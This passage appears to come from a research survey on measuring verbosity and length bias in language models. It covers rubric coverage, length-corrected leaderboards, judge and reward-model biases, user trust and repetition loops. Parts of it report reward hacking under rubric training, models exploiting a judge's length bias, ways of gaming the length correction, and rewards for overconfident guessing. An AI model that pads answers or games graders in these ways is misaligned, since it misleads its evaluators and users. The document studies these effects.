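*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses F1@K to evaluate the models it trains, argues that nobody can define the complete set of facts that an open-ended answer should contain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) try to approximate this set in *Beyond Precision*. Their program retrieves documents about the request, extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 on how directly it helps answer the request and on how central it is to the topic. The two ratings together determine the fact's importance. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, and a weighted version gives more credit for important ones.

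Jafari and colleagues also divide the number of claims in an answer by the number of listed facts, which gives a rough measure of surplus. On requests with an average of 7.4 listed facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per listed fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2, or about 60 claims per answer against 38. Gemini's roughly 20 extra claims came with recall only 1.8 points higher (44.4 percent against 42.6 percent) and precision 10 points lower (28.6 percent against 38.6 percent). They conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality.

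Their precision figures need some caution. On biographies, no model they tested scored above about 14 percent. It is hard to believe that six out of seven claims were false, and most of the unsupported claims did not contradict the evidence, so the retrieved pages probably didn't mention them. Some of Gemini's extra claims may likewise have been useful details missing from the list of seven or so facts.

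### Checklists of required content

A rubric is a list of what a good answer should contain, often written by experts, and a judge model checks the items one by one. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training AI models, describes yes-or-no items for research reports, with separate categories for required and helpful content. Each item is meant to be clear enough that a professional in the same field could score it correctly without experience in the particular niche. The separate categories matter for verbosity because an answer can include many helpful extras and still lack something essential.

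Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the rubrics in *RubricAtlas* from 3,079 Chinese financial reports. They sorted the reports into 99 types and identified the questions that recur within each type. One question for reports on oil and gas producers is which capabilities give the company an advantage over comparable companies, and whether that advantage can last. The judge checks details such as whether the report names those companies and gives comparable figures for them. A report that uses an industry average instead gets no credit for the comparison.

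The researchers tested this scoring by editing 30 reports written by AI agents. When they deleted every passage that answered one question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while scores for unrelated questions hardly changed. When they made reports 40 percent longer with irrelevant or duplicated text, the overall score rose by at most 1.1 points out of 100 compared with rescoring the unedited report, a difference within the noise. With only 30 reports tested, such padding could still earn a bonus of up to about 3 points.

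So the score responds to missing content, but a report padded in this way gets roughly the same mark as the original, and only its length reveals the padding. The researchers also did not test empty text that stays on topic, which is closer to the extra text in *Legal Research Bench*.

The number of items covered also doesn't show which ones were covered. *DRBench Pro* (2026) arranges its items in a tree and scores breadth across research directions separately from depth within them. A report that explores one direction in detail and neglects the others gets a low score for breadth, even if it satisfies as many items as a more balanced report.

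### Do longer answers cover more?

They usually do, but the relationship is loose. Fan and colleagues list the length of reports alongside a judge's score for comprehensiveness, using 100 reports from each of four commercial systems available in 2025. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 4, and a higher repetition score means less repetition.

| System | Average length (tokens) | Comprehensiveness | Repetition score |
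|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports covered the least, and the longest had the most repetition. But Qwen's reports were about 40 percent shorter than Gemini's and scored higher for comprehensiveness. Qwen may have had an advantage because the researchers had used its reports to adjust the judge's instructions.

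In Wang and colleagues' larger comparison of ten agents, a report twice as long as another scored about 6 points higher under one judge model and 4 points higher under a second. Irrelevant and duplicated text made no detectable difference in the editing test, so the longer reports probably contained more of the required analysis. Among the human reports, the longest third also covered more of the questions for their type (63 percent) than the shortest third (50 percent).

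In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases and scored the answers with rubrics written by physicians. Scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters, on a scale with a maximum of 1. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, that amounts to about 0.08. The instruction to write in detail may have changed what the models discussed as well as how much they wrote, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of length. When the researchers used the rate of 0.058 to adjust the scores of ten models, the ranking stayed the same on cases built from real laboratory reports and changed only slightly on the others.

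The link between length and score can disappear when comparing different writers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each of six judge models. But three sets of answers by one model averaged about 230 characters, three by another averaged about 520, and the two groups had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868). The paper's explanation is that an answer usually has to be longer to cover more rubric items, whereas a wordy style adds length without covering more. This is plausible, but the comparison involves only two models, and if the wordier one covered fewer rubric items, that could have hidden a small bonus for length.

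Cutting text from long answers gives more direct evidence that some of it is unnecessary. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system whose instructions list what to remove, such as introductions and filler between points, and what to always keep, such as doses and warning signs. Average length fell by over a third, from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272. The benchmark deducts points for long answers, so a smaller deduction could account for the increase, and coverage may have fallen slightly. Still, there was little sign that the cuts did harm. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged only 0.47 because they left out required content.

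Training a model on a rubric can make it verbose. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training as the model satisfied more items that required something to be present. Satisfying items that required something to be absent had essentially no relationship with length. The paper does not claim to have shown causation, but a plausible mechanism is that a model can satisfy more items by mentioning everything the rubric might require. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) similarly recommends giving a report's length alongside its citation count, because longer reports tend to have more citations.

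### Who decides what is necessary

The people who write rubrics can still disagree about what an answer needs. Wang and colleagues found that a typical professional report covered only 54 percent of the questions for its type of report. When they scored the AI agents only on the questions covered by the single report behind each task, average scores rose by 10.5 points and the agents' ranking changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking based on all the questions, compared with 0.81 for random sets of questions of the same size. Disagreement among experts doesn't explain all of this, because some types include reports on quite different subjects. But a benchmark based on one expert's answer probably includes some of that expert's habits as requirements.

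Whether a sentence is redundant also depends on the reader's purpose. Zhao and colleagues' rubrics give points for naming the medical guideline behind a conclusion, although the prompts only asked for an interpretation of the case, so a correct answer could still lose those points. The researchers defend the requirement because a clinician can use the source to check the recommendation. A patient who wants to know whether a test result is serious might find the same sentence unnecessary. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, mention regulatory disclosures, which can look redundant in an answer about a financial product but are required.

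*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tells its judge model that a long response full of useful content is not verbose, and that a short one with little content is empty rather than concise. The model still has to decide which content is useful, and it may judge that by length.

An experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* shows how this can happen. A fine-tuned version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B judged the verbosity of answers on a scale from 0 to 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds to bring its ratings closer to human ones. Even when told to compare actual with necessary length, the judge gave a 4 to long answers that people had given a 2. When explaining these errors, it wrote, "I rarely weigh whether the extra detail is actually useful". A model's explanation of its own ratings is weak evidence of how it reached them, but this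 one fits the errors. The instructions partly caused the errors, since they also told the judge to estimate length first and to give "walls of text" a 4.

Later instructions allowed a 3 or 4 only if the judge could find the same information in at least two places. Otherwise the judge was to choose a lower rating, with 2 as the default. This rule is easier to check, but it would miss a long digression that never repeats itself. Most of the human ratings in the practice examples were 1 or 2, so a judge that always answered 2 would rarely be far off. Close agreement with these ratings would therefore not show that the judge could recognise padding.

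Even the meaning of the human ratings was unclear. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted a 2 as the right amount of detail and a 1 as slightly too little. In another, it interpreted higher numbers as more verbosity, so a 1 meant brief and direct. People had given a 1 to a short code example with a brief explanation, which made the answer slightly too brief under the first interpretation and concise under the second. They had given a 2 to a reply that gave the chemical symbol for silicon along with its atomic number and some uses. YapBench would count everything after "Si" as excess. Someone doing a crossword would probably need only the symbol, but a student revising for a chemistry exam might find the atomic number useful.

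## Whether people and automatic judges reward length or content

Length bias can distort tests of models as well as their training. To find out whether people and judge models have this bias, researchers have to separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra information that longer answers often contain.

### How a taste for length enters a model

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores to people's choices with this formula:

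> probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = logistic(score of A − score of B)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 percent, and larger numbers approach 100 percent. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. The scores that best fit these choices give the longer answer an advantage of about 0.4, because logistic(0.4) is about 0.6. The raters' preference is mild, but the language model scores about 0.4 higher on average when it writes a longer answer of the same quality.

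*A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated correlations between length and reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues gave ten reward models concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4. All ten scored the concise answers lowest on average and the detailed ones highest. A detailed answer usually contains more information as well as more words, so this result alone doesn't prove length bias.

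Hu and colleagues also compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After this training, the models wrote answers 39 to 45 percent longer. Their win rate rose by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points against GPT-4's ordinary answers and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against GPT-4 answers of similar length. Most of the gain remained when the lengths were similar, so the training seems to have improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

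### Correcting a win rate for length

Length bias can also distort leaderboards. AlpacaEval, an automatic test from 2023, gives a model 805 requests, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a change of prompt can easily shift a model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

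They proposed a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It uses a formula for the judge's decisions:

> probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)
>
> length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The model term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. In the length term, φ represents how strongly length affects the judge's decisions about this model. The tanh function rises quickly near zero and then levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect.

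The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each request from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model separately, estimate the model term, φ, and how much the difficulty of a request matters.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of winning for each request, and take the average.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer to a request of average difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55 percent. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent.

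The table gives win rates in percent for three models that Dubois and colleagues tested with different prompts.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

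The correction removed nearly all of the prompt's effect for Mixtral, but only a small part of it for Claude 2.1. It also moved an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44 percent shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The biggest losses were among open models trained on human preferences, which fits the suspicion that these models had exploited the judge's length bias.

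Dubois and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 with the correction and 0.94 without it. With only 38 models in the comparison, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A developer could also game the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at full length. This gave GPT-4 answers with an uncorrected win rate of 3.7 percent a corrected rate of 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent by adding a penalty that keeps φ small. Asking a model for longer or shorter answers can also shift its corrected win rate, which varied between 23 and 29 percent for one model in *Following Length Constraints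 in Instructions* (2024).

Even without gaming, the correction can remove too much. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more of what the user asked, φ includes that advantage, so setting the length term to zero removes it along with any reward for padding.

Hu and colleagues argue from human judgments that the correction is unreliable. They asked people to compare GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its ordinary ones. People preferred the detailed answers 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent for the uncorrected judge and 54.1 percent after the correction. They preferred the concise answers 10.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent before the correction and 35.2 percent after it. The uncorrected judge was closer to people in both cases. But people may have a length bias of their own, as Dubois and colleagues note, and a method that removes length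 bias should then disagree with them. It is unclear from the human votes how much of the preference for detailed answers came from useful content.

### Separating length from information

Hu and colleagues tried to answer that question by dividing an answer's quality into two parts:

> quality = desirability + information mass

In this paper, an answer's quality is proportional to the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that a rater will accept the answer. It depends on traits such as correctness, consistency and lack of abuse, and is meant to be independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is more varied and less predictable given the request.

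To test the role of desirability, the researchers changed GPT-4's answers while keeping the information mass about the same. In one condition, they repeated the same answer three times, which added length but no information. The repeated answer's win rate against the original was below 50 percent. Answers with broad, unrelated details also lost, as did biased, illogical and abusive ones. In a second experiment, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without restricting desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

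The pasted answers are good evidence that this judge, GPT-4 Turbo, did not simply prefer whichever answer was longer. The second experiment is harder to interpret because the detailed answers had both more words and more information. Conditional entropy would also increase if an answer added a paragraph of true but unnecessary background, because it doesn't measure whether the user needs the information.

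In one of their examples, the request is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words on context, language and potential harm, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but a user with that question would not need most of it.

AdapAlpaca, an alternative to the statistical correction, compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. The automatic judge's win rates were within about 1.1 points of those from human judges. But the bands are wide, so a 30-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. The method also compares a padded answer with another long answer, so it doesn't show whether a much shorter one would have been enough.

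### Adding padding and cutting content

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two kinds of edit to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for complete answers. The first kind, used in 50 pairs, lengthened an answer by adding elaboration without new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The second kind, used in 25 pairs, cut a complete answer of about 485 words to roughly 40 percent of its length, always at the end of a sentence.

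For the padded pairs, Soumik calculated a score from −1 to +1:

> score = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

A tie counts for neither side. For the cut pairs, accuracy is the share in which the judge prefers the complete answer. Three kinds of judge should produce different combinations of results:

| Kind of judge | Score on padded pairs | Accuracy on cut pairs |
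|---|---|---|
| Cares only about length | positive | close to 1 |
| Cares about quality | zero or negative | close to 1 |
| Indifferent to both | zero | about 0.5 |

Soumik tested five judge models with three prompts between April and June 2025. The first was a short prompt that asked for a verdict and a reason, and the second required step-by-step analysis. The third combined this analysis with a scoring rubric, and the judge saw each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders.

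| Judge | Padded pairs, short prompt | Padded pairs, step by step | Padded pairs, combined | Cut pairs, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the short prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. (One line in the paper's summary gives all the judges a negative score, which is inconsistent with the table.) All five judges usually recognised the complete answer in the cut pairs.

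Soumik takes the high accuracy on the cut pairs as a sign that even Llama and the Gemini models respond to quality to some extent. They may, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also score high, since the complete answer was always longer. Only the padded pairs can distinguish the two explanations, and there were just 50 of them. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. Unless most of the other pairs were ties, a difference that small could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are probably too large to be chance.

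In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by their actual lengths, so choosing the longer answer meant choosing the original. In the other pairs, the added elaboration might have made some answers clearer, even without new facts.

Claude's preference for shorter answers disappeared under the longer judging prompts, and GPT-4o began to favour padding. A judge's length bias therefore depends partly on its instructions. But the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0 to 69.5 percent on a separate set of 400 comparisons. A developer who chose the prompt for its agreement with people would have chosen one that slightly favoured padding.

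Most of the judges responded more strongly to formatting than to length. Soumik showed them the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five clearly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57 percent of the time. Comparing a padded answer with headings to a short one in plain prose would not separate a preference for length from a preference for formatting.

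Judges are also less consistent when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers by the same model. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of such cases. Preference training often involves comparisons like these, and length may have more influence when the answers differ little in content.

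### Preferring an invented detail to an honest answer

A judge can also prefer the more detailed of two answers even when it isn't the longer one. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, the user asked for the name of the park in a photograph. One answer correctly explained that the name wasn't visible, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, recognised that the photograph didn't show one.

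Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. To measure it, they divided pairs of answers by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative one. GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3 percent of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3 percent of the rest, a gap of 59 points. When they divided the pairs by length instead, the gap was 32.9 points. In a version of the test with answers of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap was still 44.6 points.

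GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative, so some of these labels may reflect its own biases. The pairs where people preferred the less informative answer may also be harder to judge, because the error in the more informative answer is only apparent from the image. The judges made little use of the images. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's overall agreement with people only from 66.5 to 65.5 percent.

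This bias matters for overconfident speculation as well as verbosity. An answer with an invented name gives more information than one stating that the name can't be seen, so a judge with this bias rewards guessing, and correcting for length wouldn't solve the problem. Zou and colleagues had more success when they made the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with a merged, corrected version, which raised GPT-4o's agreement with people to 75.8 percent.

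### Reward models that penalise verbose answers

Attempts to remove length bias from reward models go back to at least 2023. Dubois and colleagues describe early attempts that trained a reward model to predict length along with quality, to separate the two. Developers of more recent reward models have also selected training data to discourage a preference for verbose answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that some of these efforts had gone too far. They tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four newer ones, three from the Skywork series and one from the research institute AllenAI. For school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, they had a small Llama model write correct solutions (171 words on average) and incorrect ones (184 words). The model then rewrote only the correct solutions to be much more verbose (477 words).

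A good reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one in either version. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model did so, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues developed.

| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Ordinary, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
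| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths. It reached 83.7 percent in the second column because it preferred the longer solution, which was correct there. The newer models instead favored shorter solutions. AllenAI's model preferred the incorrect solution in 19 percent of cases when the correct one was of ordinary length, and in 44 percent when the correct one was verbose.

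Many users would want a reward model to deduct some points for padding, but the deduction was sometimes larger than the credit for a correct solution. The newer models might still do well if both solutions were verbose, since the incorrect one would probably lose points too. Some of the verbose solutions may also have deserved lower scores, because the small Llama model that rewrote them could have introduced errors.

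The reward models did not score long answers lower on every kind of request. Fein and colleagues also had them score 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended AlpacaEval requests. Among answers to the same request, the three Skywork models scored longer ones slightly higher, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. Only AllenAI's model scored them slightly lower (−0.06). A reward model's bias for or against length should therefore be described for a particular kind of task.

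The correction changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for the verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for the ordinary correct ones. They then scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction, p, that represents verbosity. For each new answer, they removed the part of h that lies in this direction:

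> corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here the number p · h measures how far h extends in the direction of p. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, with p = (0, 1) and h = (3, 4), then p · h would be 4 and the corrected h would be (3, 0). The last layer can no longer use the direction of p to add or deduct points, so the method can reduce a bias for or against verbosity.

After the correction, the effect of verbosity on AllenAI's model fell from 25 percentage points to about 6, while its accuracy on ordinary solutions hardly changed. Skywork-Llama-8B improved much less. DeBERTa lost its preference for long solutions but remained close to chance, because the correction didn't enable it to check mathematics.

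The correction had small side effects. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When choosing the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, the corrected models chose a correct one 62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1 percent before the correction. Fein and colleagues calculated a new direction for the open-ended requests from answers to similar requests, so a correction based on mathematics may not be enough for other tasks.

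The same reward models also penalised hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models ranked those answers above incorrect ones less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. They usually scored an incorrect answer higher without the hedge than with it. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7 percent of the time. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for stating guesses as facts. Using the same method to remove a direction for hedging reduced the average penalty to about zero.

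### Length, tone and readers' trust

Raters compare answers side by side, but users usually see one answer and have to decide whether to believe it. A long explanation, fluent writing or a friendly, conversational tone might each increase their trust. Studies need to vary length, fluency and tone separately, because an answer can have one of these traits without the others, as when a long report is dry and hard to read.

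*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence, and also compared how well people and the model could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, though length may still help people understand an answer. Both gaps between people and the model narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, which suggests that trust can depend on wording as well as length.

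In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that varied conversational tone. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the style was more conversational.

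McVerry's article doesn't report the size of the effect or whether the two versions were equally long. If the conversational replies were longer, length could have contributed to the result.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of making people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the information before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Where checking was optional, those who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

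People may also trust an answer simply because it is there. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. This happened whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically.

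These experiments compared wrong advice with no advice, so they don't show whether a shorter, less fluent or less friendly wrong answer would have misled fewer people. Rewarding correct answers and penalising incorrect ones made participants follow the AI less and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without access to it.

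## Stress tests of reasoning models that repeat themselves

A reasoning model that gets stuck in a loop may never give an answer, because developers limit how much text it can generate. To study such loops, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems released in January 2026. They had noticed models looping on seven kinds of task and used GPT-5 to write 100 problems of each kind.

### Problems chosen to cause loops

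Three of the tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds a root by repeatedly improving a guess. One problem asks for 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places. In the other four tasks, the model has to keep track of many steps or conditions:

- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods
- finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles
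- working out who is lying when people make statements about one another
- working out hidden numbers from what other people say they know.

Every prompt includes an instruction to show each step without skipping any. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so a model that followed this instruction literally would write a huge amount of similar text even without looping.

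LoopBench counts two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a sequence of digits repeats back to back for more than 500 tokens. For example, the decimal digits of 1 ÷ 193 repeat every 192 places, but when MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was asked for 250 places, it repeated an incorrect cycle of 53 digits and didn't stop. In a statement loop, a sentence or group of sentences keeps repeating.

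Some of the problems printed in the paper are faulty. One requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places, although the 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no problem requires more than 500. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model wrote one zero per token, LoopBench would count this answer as a loop.

Another problem is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1. Except at its two ends, the path must avoid every point where the coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. No such path exists, because the sum has to pass through 3 on its way from 0 to 36. A third problem sets two contradictory conditions on the numbers at the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube, since one makes them add up to 272 and the other to 136. It is unclear how many of the 700 problems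 have faults like these, but a model could well loop on a problem because it has no solution.

### How often models loop

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model looped. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for school students, and SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in many subjects.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | LoopBench total | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA |
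|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14 | 44.86 | 62.00 | 6.67 | 7.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43 | 4.29 | 30.72 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.76 | 0.57 | 25.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.00 | 0.29 | 5.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.43 | 0.29 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |

Loops were far rarer on the ordinary tests. The 6.67 percent for AIME is only two problems out of 30.

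The gap between the first and last rows partly reflects different settings. Duan and colleagues ran the closed models at their providers' default settings and the open ones at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of 1.0, the DeepSeek model in the first row looped on only 18.71 percent of the problems.

Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. In the main test, the 12 open reasoning models had rates between 4 and 45 percent, while none of the eight other open models exceeded 3 percent. The difference was less clear at a temperature of 0.1, where the non-reasoning model Gemma-2-27B had a slightly higher rate than the reasoning model Qwen3-32B (8.28 percent against 7.57).

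Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's size and how often it looped overall. But among the three Qwen3 reasoning models, statement loops became rarer with size (10.4, 5.4 and 4.3 percent) while numerical loops became more common (18.9, 22.0 and 26.4 percent).

Reasoning models also loop on tasks that weren't chosen to make them loop. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models ordinary programming problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Some models often used up the limit before they started their answer. On the easiest set, OpenReason-7B did so for 27.7 percent of the problems, while Qwen3-32B almost never did. Of the traces that used up the limit this way, 94 percent contained a loop.

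By contrast, the program found no loop in 99 percent of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, which suggests that long traces don't necessarily loop. However, the program looked for repetition only at the end of each trace, so it would have missed a loop that the model had already left. Twist and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely token, which makes loops more common.

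The output format can also affect how often a model loops. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of its responses when prompted for structured output and in none when prompted for prose.

None of these studies tested the leading closed models of late 2026, so the figure for Claude Opus 4.1 is weak evidence of how often a current Claude model would loop.

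### From an impasse to a loop

Duan and colleagues describe how a statement loop develops, based mainly on two open models:

1. The model reaches an impasse.
2. It writes many sentences that begin with words like "But" and "Wait".
3. These sentences go over the same ideas in different words.
4. The model starts to repeat sentences word for word.
5. The repeated text makes further repetition more likely.

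The evidence for the first step comes from examples. In one puzzle, twelve people accuse or vouch for one another, and the question is who is telling the truth. Qwen3-32B found two solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. Both are correct, but such puzzles usually have a single solution, so the model concluded that it had made a mistake and looked for another approach. It then reached the same two solutions and the same conclusion, over and over. The researchers did not test whether rewriting such a puzzle to remove the impasse would prevent the loop.

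For the second step, the researchers compared 50 looping traces with 50 others. Words like "But" and "Wait" were most frequent just before the verbatim repetition began, and the model's attention to them also peaked there. Attention is the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. This is a correlation, so a hard problem could cause both the words and the loop.

Duan and colleagues studied repeated meaning using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. They averaged these for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups. In the traces they show, the groups began to recur in a regular order before the wording did. But sentences in the same group don't always mean the same thing. One group contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which propose different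 next steps. The regular order may therefore reflect a repeated sentence style as well as repeated ideas.

When word-for-word repetition begins, entropy drops almost to zero. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so a value near zero means one token is almost certain. The drop is partly just another description of the loop, since repeated text is easy to predict.

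The fifth step would explain why loops last. The two models paid most attention to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent 128. Once those 128 tokens are all part of a loop, they make further repetition more likely. Duan and colleagues only observed this pattern and did not change the models' attention to see whether the loop would stop.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tested a method for reducing loops on prompts that provoke them, including questions that leave out a necessary fact. A program monitored each model's attention and, when it detected a problem, shifted the attention towards the pattern seen in normal reasoning. The average loop rate for five models fell from 37.0 to 27.2 percent, and their average accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

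This is evidence that attention helps cause or sustain loops. But nearly three-quarters of the loops remained, and for the recent model Qwen3.6-27B the rate fell only from 28.8 to 26.4 percent. The method also changed both the weight on particular repeated words and the balance between the prompt and the newer text, so it doesn't isolate the pattern that Duan and colleagues describe.

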